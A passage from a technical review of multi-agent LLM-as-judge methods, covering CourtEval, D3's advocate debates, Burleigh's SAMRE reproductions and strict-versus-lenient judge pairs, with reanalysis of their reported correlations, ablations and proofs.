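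The description and the algorithm also have different stopping rules. In the description, a signal from either the critic or the defender ends the exchange, while in the algorithm both must report no issue in the same round. That should seldom happen, since both are instructed to find fault. Kumar and colleagues write that their critic always raises new criticism in the next round, unlike ChatEval's agents, which tend to agree with a convincing wrong score. If so, the algorithm would nearly always run until it reached the limit on rounds. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to choose between two versions that could behave quite differently.

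The courtroom names are also a little misleading. A defence lawyer speaks for the accused, which here would be the summary, but CourtEval's defender defends the score, or at least opposes the critic. When the first score is too high, the critic argues against the text and the defender argues for it. When the first score is too low, as in the fluency example, a good critic argues for the text and the defender has to protect an unfairly harsh score. The defender is therefore only sometimes an advocate in this report's sense.

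### Three summaries of one football story

Kumar and colleagues print three cases about the same news story, in which the footballer Jordan Henderson agrees a new contract with Liverpool. Each case concerns the coherence of a different machine-written summary.

| | Humans | First score | Critic | Defender | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second summary | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
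| Third summary | 4 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 2 |

For the first summary, the grader began with a 3. The critic pointed out mistakes in that assessment and proposed a 1. The defender replied that this was too harsh and proposed a 2. The grader agreed with the defender, reasoning that the summary was badly flawed but still had a basic structure and conveyed some information about the contract. Its final score of 2 matched the human score.

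Kumar and colleagues present this as a case of the defender correcting the critic, which is fair, although the defender offered a compromise rather than defending the original score. The average of the three scores would also have been 2, so we can't tell from this example whether the grader needed the arguments.

The second summary better illustrates what a meta-reviewer can add. The three opening scores were 3, 2 and 3, so a vote would have given 3. The grader sided with the critic and gave 2, again matching the humans. Its reasons were that the summary left out the length of the contract and the pay rise, ended abruptly, and repeated itself. The omission seems to fit relevance, a separate criterion, better than coherence, although the evaluation steps for coherence that these systems take from G-Eval do mention covering the key points.

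A similar objection led to a wrong score for the third summary. CourtEval gave it a 2 for missing context and weak transitions, while the humans gave it a 4. This summary does include the pay figure. It is easy to object that a summary lacks context, since every summary leaves things out by design, but the grader does not seem to have discounted the objection for that reason.

The third case comes from the paper's error analysis, where Kumar and colleagues found three patterns in CourtEval's mistakes, mainly on fluency. In all three, the system is too harsh. It takes off too much for small slips in capitalisation or spacing, often giving a 2 or 3 where people gave a 4 or 5. It penalises informal phrases such as "put pen-to-paper", which readers of sports news accept. It also marks down abrupt transitions in summaries that people find coherent. Kumar and colleagues added the defender partly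 to prevent undue penalties, but it didn't stop these. They don't say how common the errors are.

### Results on two sets of human ratings

SummEval contains 100 news articles, each with 16 machine-written summaries. People rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The second test set has 60 conversations from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about given facts. Each conversation has six possible replies, which people rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness, meaning how well a reply uses the facts.

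Kumar and colleagues calculated a correlation within each article or conversation and then averaged the results, so the figures measure how well a judge ranks 16 summaries of the same article or six replies to the same conversation. This table gives the average Spearman correlation over the four criteria in each set.

| Model | SummEval: G-Eval | SummEval: DEBATE | SummEval: CourtEval | Topical-Chat: G-Eval | Topical-Chat: DEBATE | Topical-Chat: CourtEval |
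|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.290 | 0.424 | 0.446 | 0.322 | 0.444 | 0.454 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.342 | 0.421 | 0.452 | 0.380 | 0.469 | 0.507 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.394 | 0.463 | 0.492 | 0.414 | 0.497 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4o | 0.517 | 0.592 | 0.621 | 0.622 | 0.685 | 0.736 |

CourtEval comes first in every comparison, but DEBATE achieves most of the same gain over the single-agent judge. With GPT-4o on SummEval, CourtEval is 0.104 above G-Eval and DEBATE is 0.075 above it. Taken at face value, the table suggests that attacking the score helps a good deal and adding a defender helps a little more.

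Kumar and colleagues also tested MAD (Multi-Agent Debate), in which one agent argues the affirmative side, another argues the negative side, and a judge decides. Of the methods they compared, it looks most like an advocate, a critic and a meta-reviewer. With GPT-4o, MAD scored 0.525 on SummEval and 0.670 on Topical-Chat, which were 0.008 and 0.048 higher than G-Eval. ChatEval scored 0.524 on SummEval. Extra calls and open disagreement evidently did not produce a large gain on the summaries. MAD's developers designed it to encourage divergent thinking, so it may not have suited this task.

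On Topical-Chat, how far CourtEval leads DEBATE depends on which DEBATE result is used. Kumar and colleagues ran DEBATE with GPT-4o and got 0.685. Kim and colleagues had reported 0.729 with an older GPT-4, which leaves CourtEval ahead by 0.007. On SummEval, DEBATE's two results are almost the same (0.592 and 0.597).

Some of the published figures also follow exact patterns. With Gemini on Topical-Chat, all eight of CourtEval's correlations for the separate criteria are exactly 0.010 above DEBATE's. With GPT-4o on SummEval, the ten figures in each row are proportional to those Kim and colleagues published for GPT-4. Multiplying Kim and colleagues' row for DEBATE by 0.992 gives the new row for DEBATE to three decimal places, and multiplying the same row by 1.04 gives the row for CourtEval. The corresponding factors are 0.992 for ChatEval and 0.97 for G-Eval. The separate criteria therefore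 don't count as separate confirmations of CourtEval's lead. On SummEval with GPT-4o, for example, its lead over DEBATE is 4.8% for every criterion, apart from rounding.

Kumar and colleagues then varied the number of rounds. Agreement with humans improved on all four SummEval criteria up to the fourth round, after which individual criteria rose and fell while their average stayed roughly level. To save money, they ran this test on a random 30% of the data, which makes the random error about 1.8 times as large as on the full set. The result is still plausible because DEBATE also levelled off at four rounds on SummEval and declined slightly at five.

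### How much of the gain to credit to the argument

Kumar and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A rough calculation suggests that the lead over G-Eval is too large to be noise, but the lead over DEBATE could be noise. If two rankings of n items are unrelated, their Spearman correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.26 for 16 summaries. Averaging over 100 articles reduces that to about 0.026, close to CourtEval's 0.029 lead over DEBATE. For Topical-Chat, with six replies and 60 conversations, the same calculation gives 0.058. Averaging over four criteria should reduce the error, as should having both systems score the same texts.

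Repeatedly resampling the articles would show whether the difference between CourtEval and DEBATE is larger than expected by chance. This requires article-by-article results but no further model calls. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Scoring the Wrong Question* to calculate 95% intervals, after scoring the same 1,600 summaries with G-Eval's prompts and seven open models.

CourtEval also used far more computation than the single-agent judge, and Kumar and colleagues report no baseline with an equal number of calls. They estimate that four rounds take about 12 times as long as G-Eval. They ran every model at temperature 0, which makes the output nearly the same each time, so repeating the single judge's call would not have been a useful baseline. They would have needed a higher temperature or several different prompts. ChatEval's ensemble of different prompts recovered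 1.8 of the 6.3 points that discussion gained with ChatGPT, and 0.7 of 3.0 with GPT-4.

The prompts differ as well. Kumar and colleagues took G-Eval's task descriptions and added an instruction to reason step by step, and their grader explains its first score. Kim and colleagues describe G-Eval as returning only a score. Some of the improvement could therefore already be present in the grader's first score, before the critic writes anything. CourtEval produces that score every time it runs, so comparing it with the human ratings would have required no extra model calls. This would also have been the most informative baseline, because everything else about the grader stays the same.

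A prompting method without opposed roles can also raise these correlations. The method in *Check-Eval* (2024) judges a text against a checklist. It reached a correlation of 0.605 on SummEval's consistency criterion, 0.098 above the result the paper quotes for G-Eval. On the same criterion, CourtEval with GPT-4o scored 0.087 above the CourtEval paper's own run of G-Eval. The two comparisons use different runs of G-Eval, so they don't show that a checklist is better, but they show that a gain of this size doesn't require a debate.

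DEBATE's neutral critic is the main evidence that attacking the score matters. With that critic, the scorer was also told to reason and could revise its score, but agreement did not improve until the critic had to attack the score. Nobody has run the corresponding test for the defender, which would compare CourtEval with and without it, using the same prompts, stopping rule and number of rounds. Comparing CourtEval with DEBATE doesn't isolate the defender's effect, because the critic's prompt and the stopping rule also changed. A further test could replace the defender with a second critic to show whether a third agent helps only when it defends the score.

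Kumar and colleagues report only correlations, which would not show whether CourtEval's scores are too high or too low by a constant amount. Their error analysis gives some reason to suspect that they are. The closest available evidence comes from DEBATE, for which Kim and colleagues published how often the system and the human raters gave each score. DEBATE's average scores, calculated from those figures, are within 0.13 points of the human averages on all four SummEval criteria. A critic that attacks the score therefore does not seem to lower scores overall, presumably because it can object to a low score as easily as to a high one. DEBATE did give more extreme scores than the human raters, though. It gave 7.7% of summaries the lowest mark for fluency, while the raters gave that mark to 0.6%.

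Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did measure errors in the scores in *CollabEval*, which uses a panel of different models that discuss a summary cooperatively. They counted how often the panel gave exactly the human score. The panel beat the best single model on relevance (49.5% against 47.7%) and coherence (40.4% against 38.9%), was level on fluency, and did worse on consistency (48.2% against 55.9%). When it was wrong about consistency, its score was too low 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that 87% of the summaries have a human rating of 5 for consistency, so on comparable labels a judge that always answered 5 would have beaten both the panel and the single models, though it would be useless for ranking summaries.

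The baseline is also hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues could not replicate G-Eval's published performance, which they attribute to missing details, undisclosed prompts and changes to the models since its release. Their run with GPT-4 gave 0.600 on consistency, whereas *Check-Eval* quotes 0.507. A reproducibility study in French, *AllSummedUp* (2025), ran G-Eval with two open models and found a correlation on fluency 0.45 below the published value. Two runs of the same judge can therefore differ by several times the 0.029 gap between CourtEval and DEBATE. A comparison within one paper avoids some of this problem, but only if its authors implement every baseline with equal care.

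There seems to be no independent replication of CourtEval. Yu's review repeats the reported gains without rerunning the system. In the nearest independent test on SummEval, Song and colleagues found a lower correlation for their strict and lenient pair (0.409) than for a single judge (0.458). Their design averages two scores, whereas in CourtEval one grader keeps control of the score and a critic attacks it, so their result does not directly contradict CourtEval's.

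## D3: an advocate for each answer, a judge and a jury

CourtEval judges one text at a time, so its defender can only defend a score. D3 compares two answers to the same question and gives each its own advocate. The advocates oppose each other, so D3 needs no separate critic. Bandi and Harrasse (2024) described the first version in *Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models through Iterative Debates*, and Harrasse and colleagues presented a revised version in March 2026 at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference. They report that D3 matched human raters about 13 percentage points more often than a single-call judge did. It is unclear from their figures how much of that gain comes from the advocates, and the first independent test has a code fault that makes it hard to use as evidence either way.

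### How MORE and SAMRE reach a verdict

D3 has two protocols. In Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation (MORE), each answer gets three advocates.

1. Three calls each write a short case for the first answer, and three others do the same for the second. Every advocate sees both answers.
2. For each side, a further call merges the three cases into one of under 150 words, keeping the best points and repairing weak ones.
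3. The judge, which is D3's meta-reviewer, reads the question, the answers and the two merged cases. It gives each side up to 20 points on each of six criteria: relevance, accuracy, depth, clarity, reasoning, and how well the side deals with its opponent's points.
4. The answer with the higher total, out of 120, wins.

Single-Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) has one advocate per answer and up to four rounds.

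1. Each advocate writes a short case. From the second round on, it also sees its opponent's last argument and the judge's feedback.
2. The judge scores both sides on the same six criteria and writes new feedback.
3. If the same answer leads in two consecutive rounds, the debate stops.
4. The answer with the higher average score over all rounds wins. An optional jury of five further calls can read the debate and decide by majority vote instead.

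The 2026 version also gives the debate a token budget. The printed advocate prompts seem to be under the wrong headings, which matters to anyone rebuilding D3. The prompt listed for SAMRE is written for an advocate collaborating with "fellow advocates", but in SAMRE each advocate works alone. The prompt listed for MORE refers to the opponent's last argument and the latest feedback, but MORE has only one round.

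Because of its stopping rule, SAMRE probably gives the same verdict on most questions as a single round would. If the first answer leads by 95 to 87 in round one and by 96 to 85 in round two, the debate stops and the first answer wins on its average score, as it would have after one round. The same is true whenever one answer leads from the start and the rule ends the debate after two rounds. Harrasse and colleagues found that round two had settled most verdicts. More rounds can change the winner only if the judge switches to the other answer or starts with a tie. The second round is also not an independent check, because the judge's prompt includes its earlier scores.

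D3 has no call dedicated to finding faults. Each advocate praises its own answer and criticises the other only to help its side. The answer about boiling pasta on a mountain, for example, explained the physics correctly but got the cooking time backwards. Pointing this out would help the advocate of a rival answer with the right cooking time, but if both answers had it wrong, it would help neither side. Missing a shared mistake does little harm when the judge only has to pick the better answer. However, it means a high score from D3 isn't good evidence that an answer is correct.

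The judge also awards points for things that human raters never saw. They compared two answers without any debate, whereas a sixth of D3's points depend on how well a side deals with its opponent, so a skilled advocate can earn points for a poor answer. Under the feedback prompt, the judge is also supposed to help both sides so that the debate leads to "more divergent scores in future rounds". A wider gap makes a verdict look more certain without making it more likely to be right.

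### Accuracy in 2024 and in 2026

The main test uses MT-Bench, which has six models' answers to 80 questions and about 3,300 expert preferences between pairs of those answers. The two versions of the paper report very different accuracies for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 85% | 72.5% |
| MORE | 88% | 85.1% |
| SAMRE | 90% | 86.3% |
| SAMRE without the jury | 92% | |

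Harrasse and colleagues also tested D3 on AlignBench, a set of questions in Chinese, and on AUTO-J, which has paired answers to many kinds of requests. They report state-of-the-art agreement with human raters across the three test sets.

The gain from MORE on MT-Bench grew from 3 points in the 2024 version to 12.6 in the 2026 version, mostly because the single-call judge got worse. Its score fell by 12.5 points, while MORE's fell by 2.9. A harder selection of pairs or a stricter way of counting ties should have lowered both scores. The baseline's prompt is the same in both versions, so something else must have caused its drop, perhaps the model snapshot or how the program read the scores. MORE's 2026 score is almost the same as the single call's 2024 score, which is also in line with the 85% that others quote for strong judges on MT-Bench when they leave out ties.

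The jury results also differ between the two versions. In the 2024 version, SAMRE did better without a jury for all six models tested, by one or two points each, and Bandi and Harrasse credited the advocates and the repeated rounds for the improvement. In the 2026 breakdown, most of the gain appears when the jury grows from one member to five.

Even with a stable baseline, the comparison would mix the effect of debate with the effect of a better prompt. The debate judge is told to analyse each argument "meticulously" and justify every score in detail. The single-call judge is told to keep its explanation concise, and its prompt includes "Don't overthink!" It gives its scores before explaining them, so the explanation can't improve the scores. The prompt also describes the task as scoring a debate and includes how well each answer addresses its opponent's points, although there are no opponents.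 A fair baseline would give the single call the debate judge's instructions without the parts about advocates.

The 2026 paper has one more comparison that bears on the advocates. With Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model, as the evaluator on 100 MT-Bench questions, these were the results:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single call | 68.3% |
| PRD, another method with several model judges | 71.5% |
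| ChatEval | 73.1% |
| MORE | 73.9% |

Harrasse and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains come from D3's architecture, since they persist with an open model. But the gain is less than half as large as with GPT-4 Turbo, and ChatEval, whose agents discuss both answers without having to take a side, achieves 4.8 of the 5.6 points. MORE's lead of only 0.8 points suggests that fixed sides add little to what discussion and extra calls already provide. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each accuracy is roughly ±9 points, so the order of the last two rows could easily change on another set of questions.

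### Whether the ablation isolates the advocates

An ablation changes a system one part at a time to see how much each part contributes. These are the main steps in D3's ablation on MT-Bench:

| Configuration | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One juror without a persona | 72.5% | |
| Five jurors without personas | 81.3% | +8.8 |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | +3.8 |

A persona here is a line in the prompt that gives the juror a background. The original five are an environmental activist, a social worker, a business owner, a technology entrepreneur and a retired ethics professor.

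Neither step adds or removes only the advocates. The first row matches the single-call judge's score and the last matches MORE's, so the whole gain seems to come from the number of jurors and their personas. The implication for the advocates depends on what the jurors had read.

If the lone juror read the advocates' arguments, it still did no better than a judge that hadn't, so the arguments didn't help a single reader, though they might have helped a group. If the lone juror didn't read them, the first row is the ordinary baseline under another name. In that case, either the arguments were added along with the five jurors and the 8.8 points combine two changes, or they were never added and a jury alone matched MORE. Harrasse and colleagues write that their ablations isolate the contribution of debate. To do that, they would need the same five jurors, with the same personas and instructions,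 to judge the same pairs with and without the advocates' texts.

Another published figure gives some reason to think that going from one juror to five changed more than the number of votes. Pairs of the five persona jurors agreed on 89.5% of questions on average, which limits how much voting can help. A majority vote gains most when three jurors are right and two are wrong, a split in which six of the ten possible pairs disagree. If all the disagreement came from such splits, they would occur on 0.105/0.6 = 17.5% of questions. The vote would be right on all of these, while two fifths of the jurors would be wrong on each, so the vote would beat the average juror by at most 0.4 × 17.5 = 7 points.

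Going from one juror to five without personas added 8.8 points. By the same calculation, these jurors would have to disagree in at least 13.2% of pairs, compared with 10.5% for jurors with five different personas. It would be odd for jurors with identical prompts to disagree more than jurors with different ones. Earlier work on juries made up of one model found that their votes were often close to duplicates. Either the lone juror happened to be worse than a typical member of the five, or the two configurations differ in something besides the number of jurors. That difference could be the advocates' arguments, which would count in D3's favor, or a better scoring prompt.

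The accuracies by category are also inconsistent with the overall accuracy of 85.1% with personas. Harrasse and colleagues report 80.6% for one category of questions and 80.9% for the other, and the overall figure should lie between those two however many questions each category contains. The category results must therefore come from a different run or a different set of questions. The discrepancy of more than four points is larger than the 3.8 points credited to the personas, so readers should be cautious about adding up gains across the paper's tables.

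Harrasse and colleagues tested the effect of personas separately. They drew ten random sets of five personas from a pool of 50 and had each set judge 120 questions. Accuracy averaged 85.9%, compared with 86.1% for the original five personas and 82.7% for jurors without personas. The standard deviation across the random sets was only 0.7 points. If each set had judged its own sample of 120 questions, chance alone would have produced a spread of about 3 points, so the sets presumably all judged the same questions. The small spread then shows that the choice of personas hardly matters, but it doesn't show that the gain from using personas, about four questions out of 120, would appear on other questions.

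Harrasse and colleagues conclude that diversity among the jurors matters more than any particular persona, which fits these numbers. The environmental activist persona, for example, has no obvious advantage in judging Python code. But this diversity doesn't depend on opposed critiques. No juror is prompted to favour either answer, and the same five personas could form a jury without any debate.

Harrasse and colleagues also tracked the gap between the two scores in each round. It reached up to 20 points by the second round on coding questions, compared with 8 to 11 on reasoning and ethics questions and 0 to 6 on writing, roleplay and mathematics. (MT-Bench has no ethics category, so the label presumably covers some of its humanities questions.) They attribute the wide gaps in coding to its clear standard of correctness, but mathematics has at least as clear a standard and some of the smallest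 gaps. One possible reason is that the judge often couldn't identify the correct solution, and two confident advocates didn't help. Harrasse and colleagues interpret small, stable gaps as a sign that the debate can stop early. This saves calls, but a stable gap may only mean that the judge has settled on the wrong answer.

### What the theorems assume

Both versions of the paper include mathematical arguments for debate. In the 2026 version, one result is about repeated rounds and another about additional advocates.

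The first says that, as rounds accumulate, the estimated gap between the scores concentrates around the true difference in quality, and the chance of choosing the worse answer goes to zero. This follows if the judge's scores are centred on the true difference, because noise then averages out. But that is the very thing one would want to establish about an LLM judge, and the model assumes it. Suppose the gap in round r is

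gᵣ = Δ + b + εᵣ,

where Δ is the true difference, b is a constant bias of the judge and εᵣ is noise that averages to zero. The mean over many rounds approaches Δ + b. If the first answer is really 5 points better but the judge likes the style of the second by 8 points, the mean approaches −3, and every further round makes the judge more certain of the wrong winner. The theorem covers only the case b = 0. Position bias, a weakness for padding, and an error that every call shares would all contribute to b. In any case, SAMRE runs for at most four rounds and usually has its verdict by the second, so a result about the long run says little about it.

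The 2024 version is also inconsistent about whether a large gap is desirable. Its analysis of repeated rounds treats the gap as a measure of disagreement or uncertainty, and counts a round that widens it as a setback. But its analysis of multiple advocates treats a wider gap as the goal, because it separates the better answer from the worse.

The second result is the claim that more advocates increase the expected gap. Let G₁ be the score that a single advocate's case earns for the better answer and G₂ the same for the worse answer. With k advocates per side, the model takes the best case on each side, and M₁ and M₂ are the scores of those best cases. The proof depends on the step

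E[M₁] − E[G₁] ≥ E[M₂] − E[G₂],

where E is the expected value. It means that choosing the best of several cases helps the better answer at least as much as it helps the worse one. Nothing guarantees this.

It fails in a simple case where the better answer always earns 10 points and the worse answer earns 0 or 8 with equal chance, depending on whether its advocate finds a persuasive argument. With one advocate each, the worse answer averages 4, so the expected gap is 6. With three, the worse answer earns 0 only if all three advocates fail, which happens one time in eight, so it averages 7 and the expected gap falls to 3. With k advocates the gap is 2 + 8/2ᵏ, which shrinks towards 2 as k grows.

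In that example the better answer still wins every time. If it always earned 7 instead of 10, its average with one advocate each would still be higher, 7 to 4, but it would lose half the time. With three advocates each, it would lose seven times out of eight, so the extra advocates would make the verdict much worse.

In real debates, choosing the best of three cases could plausibly help the wrong answer more, because its cases may vary more in quality. A correct answer is easy to defend, so three advocates may produce similar, equally good cases. Most defenses of a wrong answer will be weak, but one of the three may contain an excuse that fools the judge. If scores on both sides follow normal distributions, taking the best of three raises each side's expected score by about 0.85 of its standard deviation. The expected gap between the two answers therefore grows only if the better answer's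 scores vary more, and stays the same if both vary equally.

The 2024 paper makes the stronger claim that the gap is larger with several advocates whenever its assumptions hold, and concludes from this that MORE needs fewer rounds than an iterative debate to separate the answers. Both claims fail in the same example. MORE may still work well in practice, because the merging call doesn't simply choose one case, and a judge may learn something from three cases that no single score captures. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, so a designer would have to test one advocate per side against three.

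### Burleigh's first reproduction

The most detailed outside check of D3 is about SAMRE. Tyler Burleigh (2025), in *A test of the Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) method*, began from the suspicion that the 2024 paper had compared its debate with a poor baseline. Burleigh, who works on LLM evaluation, had several objections to the single-call prompt:

- It doesn't mark where the question and the answers begin and end.
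- It makes the model add up its own scores, although models make arithmetic mistakes and a program could do the sum.
- It leaves unclear whether the model should reason before it scores or afterwards.
- It uses an unusual scale of 1 to 20 and gives only loose instructions about the format.

He also thought it unfair to compare one call with several rounds of scoring. He suggested giving the baseline as many rounds as SAMRE, but didn't do so in this first test.

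His own prompt puts each input between tags, asks for a short analysis of both answers before each score, and leaves the arithmetic to the program. He ran it against SAMRE without a jury on 500 MT-Bench conversations, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. He measured human agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0. The single call reached 0.364 and SAMRE only 0.215. Burleigh concluded that SAMRE is inferior to a well-written single-call prompt.

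The code printed with the post does not support that conclusion. It defines a SAMRE scoring prompt with places for both advocates' arguments, but never uses it. The SAMRE judge scores the answers with the baseline's prompt instead. The program tries to insert the arguments into that prompt, but the prompt has no place for them, and Python's formatting function silently ignores extra inputs. The scoring judge therefore never receives the advocates' arguments. A separate call uses them to write feedback, but that feedback goes only to the advocates, so it doesn't affect the scores either.

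As printed, both halves of the experiment send the same prompt to the same model, except that the SAMRE half sends it at least twice and averages the scores. Burleigh set the temperature to 0, so the second round should nearly repeat the first and end the debate. The two alphas should therefore be almost equal, but they differ by 0.149.

The published numbers therefore probably came from something other than the published code. One possible explanation is that the program reused results from an earlier version of the code with different prompts. It saves the result for each conversation to a file and, if it finds that file on a later run, loads the old result without checking which prompts produced it.

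If the judge did read the arguments in an earlier version, a second error could explain SAMRE's low score. Under the printed prompt, both advocates must argue for Candidate A. The judge would then read praise for A labelled as a defence of B, which might well lower its agreement with people. This is a guess that only the saved results could confirm.

Burleigh's experiment gives a usable estimate of how well one call to a small model agreed with human raters on these conversations, an alpha of 0.364. It can't show that advocates' arguments make a judge worse, because as printed the judge had no access to them. It also doesn't show that the original baseline was unfair, because he didn't run the original prompt for comparison. His criticisms of that prompt don't depend on the experiment, and most of them seem right.

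### The second attempt

A week later Burleigh published a new test, *Challenging SAMRE* (2025). He doesn't mention the first post or its error in it, but the new code corrects both faults. The scoring judge now reads the two defences, and each advocate defends its own answer. Burleigh also ran the original baseline prompt this time, and he had his own prompt score each pair as many times as SAMRE did. He used GPT-4o-mini again, on a sample of 300 MT-Bench pairs.

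| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha | Matthews correlation | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burleigh's single-call prompt, repeated | 0.411 | 0.482 | 68.4% |
| SAMRE without a jury | 0.369 | 0.401 | 67.0% |
| Original single-call prompt | 0.321 | 0.417 | 62.8% |

The Matthews correlation measures how well two sets of yes-or-no labels match. Burleigh counted ties as wins for the second answer when calculating it, which may be why SAMRE scores slightly below the original prompt on this measure but above it on the other two.

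Burleigh's prompt does best on all three measures. It also needed far fewer calls, since each round of SAMRE takes four (two advocates, feedback and scoring) and each repetition of the baseline takes one. The extra repetitions probably added little, because at temperature 0 their outputs are nearly the same as the first call's.

Burleigh describes the differences as significant but reports no significance tests. His prompt's lead over SAMRE in raw agreement is about four pairs, which is too few to be significant. Even if the two methods differed in correctness on only four pairs, and his prompt was right on all of them, a split at least that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. If they differed on more pairs, the evidence would be weaker. His prompt's lead over the original baseline is about 16 pairs, which would be significant at the 5% level if the two differed in correctness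 on fewer than about 65. His saved results would show how many pairs they differed on, without any new model calls.

The original baseline was also at an unfair disadvantage in this test because its prompt, as printed in the code, has the bare word "question" where the user's question should go. The judge therefore had to compare the two answers without seeing the question, although it could often have inferred it from them. Burleigh's prompt and SAMRE's both include the question. Some of SAMRE's 4.2-point lead over the original baseline, and some of the 5.6-point lead of Burleigh's prompt, may come from this omission rather than from the debate or the better prompt.

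The comparison between SAMRE and Burleigh's prompt doesn't have that problem, but the two differ in their scoring as well as in whether they use a debate. SAMRE kept the paper's scoring prompt, which used a scale of 1 to 20 and left the model to add up the scores. The program also took the first pair of numbers in round brackets as the final score, so if the model had put its relevance scores in round brackets, relevance alone would have decided the round. The single call had the improved prompt and safer arithmetic. The test shows that, with this model, a single call with a carefully written prompt did about as well as a debate with a clumsy one. It doesn't show whether adding a debate to the careful prompt would help.

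Burleigh's first post was supposed to answer that question. He had rewritten SAMRE's scoring prompt in the same format as his baseline, so that the main difference would be the advocates' arguments, but the mistake in the code removed that difference. Rerunning the experiment would require changing one line to give the judge the right prompt and making a small correction so that the second advocate defends Candidate B.

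Harrasse and colleagues have not replied to either post in print. The 2026 paper doesn't cite Burleigh, and its single-call baseline still uses the prompt he criticised.

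## Essays and summaries: strict and lenient judges

CourtEval and D3 both end with a judge that reads the arguments and decides. Song and colleagues removed that last step and averaged the final scores of a strict and a lenient judge. On school essays and news summaries, the average agreed less well with human raters than the score from a single call, mainly because the strict judge pulled it down. The summaries come from SummEval, where CourtEval had reported a clear gain.

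### Ten calls against one

The test used 600 Korean essays, 100 on each of six topics, which two trained raters had marked for content, organisation and expression. It also used 700 summaries of 100 articles, written by seven systems. The six models tested were GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In each run, a single model filled every role and gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5.

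Song and colleagues compared five conditions:

- a single-call judge
- a strict judge alone
- a strict and a lenient judge, who score separately and then revise four times after reading each other's scores and reasons
- the same pair, with all numbers removed from the messages they exchange
- two judges who share one neutral prompt and revise together in the same way

An appendix also tests a lenient judge on its own. Each pair makes ten calls per text, which gives it much more computation than the single judge.

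Under the strict essay prompt, the judge must assume the essay has flaws. One of the prompt's rules, translated into English, is "If there is no specific evidence, score that criterion 3 or below." The lenient prompt has a matching rule that an essay without obvious flaws should get at least a 3.

These are the averages over the six models. The mean scores for the lenient judge follow from its reported distance to the human mean.

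| Condition | Essays: RMSE | Essays: correlation | Essays: mean score | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: correlation | Summaries: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.345 | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.935 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.733 | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.672 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 3.572 | 0.498 | 0.417 | 4.228 |
| Strict and lenient pair | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.900 | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.831 |
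| Same pair, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.767 | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.667 |
| Neutral pair | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.249 | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.964 |
| Human raters | | | 3.486 | | | 4.285 |

The strict and lenient pair did worse than the single judge on both measures and both tasks. The neutral pair came much closer to the single judge, and on summaries its error was not significantly different (p = 0.32). Extra calls and discussion therefore did not improve results on average, and giving the judges opposed stances clearly made results worse.

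The lenient judge had the smallest error, but it ranked the texts slightly worse than the single judge. Song and colleagues suspect that its low error is an artefact of generous human scores, which seems right. A stance prompt moves all scores up or down, and on these texts moving them up happened to bring them closer to the raters' scores. The error also depends on how the essay marks were converted. The raters gave up to 25 points for content and up to 10 for each of the other criteria, and Song and colleagues rescaled these to a maximum of 5. The models chose between verbal levels such as "average" and "good". A mark of 70% becomes 3.5, which may not mean the same as a score halfway between "average" and "good".

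### Why the joint score falls below the midpoint

The two judges' joint score was closer to the strict judge's score than to the lenient judge's. On essays, the pair's mean score was 2.90, below the midpoint of their separate scores, (2.733 + 3.572)/2 = 3.15. On summaries, the pair gave 3.83, and the midpoint was 3.95. A weighted average would give the same scores with about 80% of the weight on the strict judge for essays and 71% for summaries.

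The two judges' essay scores converged mainly because the lenient judge lowered its own. After the last round, their scores differed by only 0.176 on average. The lenient judge's mean must therefore have ended no higher than 2.99, at least 0.58 below its mean when judging alone. If it still ended above the strict judge's mean, the strict judge's mean rose by at most 0.17.

Song and colleagues also argue that the lenient prompt has only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect, but they exaggerate the difference by measuring both effects from the human mean. Measured from the single judge, the strict prompt lowers essay scores by 0.61 and the lenient prompt raises them by 0.23. On summaries, the lenient prompt has a slightly larger effect, raising scores by 0.29 while the strict prompt lowers them by 0.26. (The single judge's prompt for summaries already asks for a "strict and consistent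 evaluator", which may have lowered that baseline a little.) The pair's shortfall from the midpoint is the same with either baseline, so the finding that the strict stance dominates the discussion still holds.

The wording of the revision prompts may partly explain the strict judge's pull. In the essay version, the strict judge is allowed to raise a score that was too harsh, while the lenient judge must lower any high score that lacks evidence. The summary prompts are more even, since each judge must correct its own excess. The strict judge's pull was also weaker on summaries, which is consistent with this explanation.

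The same pattern may appear elsewhere when both judges must accept only what they can find in the text, because this rule favors specific complaints, even minor ones. A strict judge can point to a misspelled word or an abrupt transition, and the lenient judge can verify it. The lenient judge often argues that nothing is seriously wrong, which is harder to support with a quotation.

Some of the drop on essays may not be due to stance, since the neutral pair also ended about 0.1 points below the single judge. As printed, the revision prompts repeat the criteria but don't describe what each score from 1 to 5 means, so a judge has less guidance when revising its score than when first giving it.

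Song and colleagues had also considered anchoring, the tendency of a number one has just seen to influence one's own estimate, as an explanation. Hiding the scores, which should have helped if anchoring caused the problem, raised the error on both tasks and more than doubled the final gap between the judges. The joint scores fell to almost exactly the level of the strict judge alone. Visible scores seem to have limited the error and disagreement, perhaps because a list of five faults reads worse when one can't see that the judge who wrote it still gave the essay a 3.

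### Differences between the models

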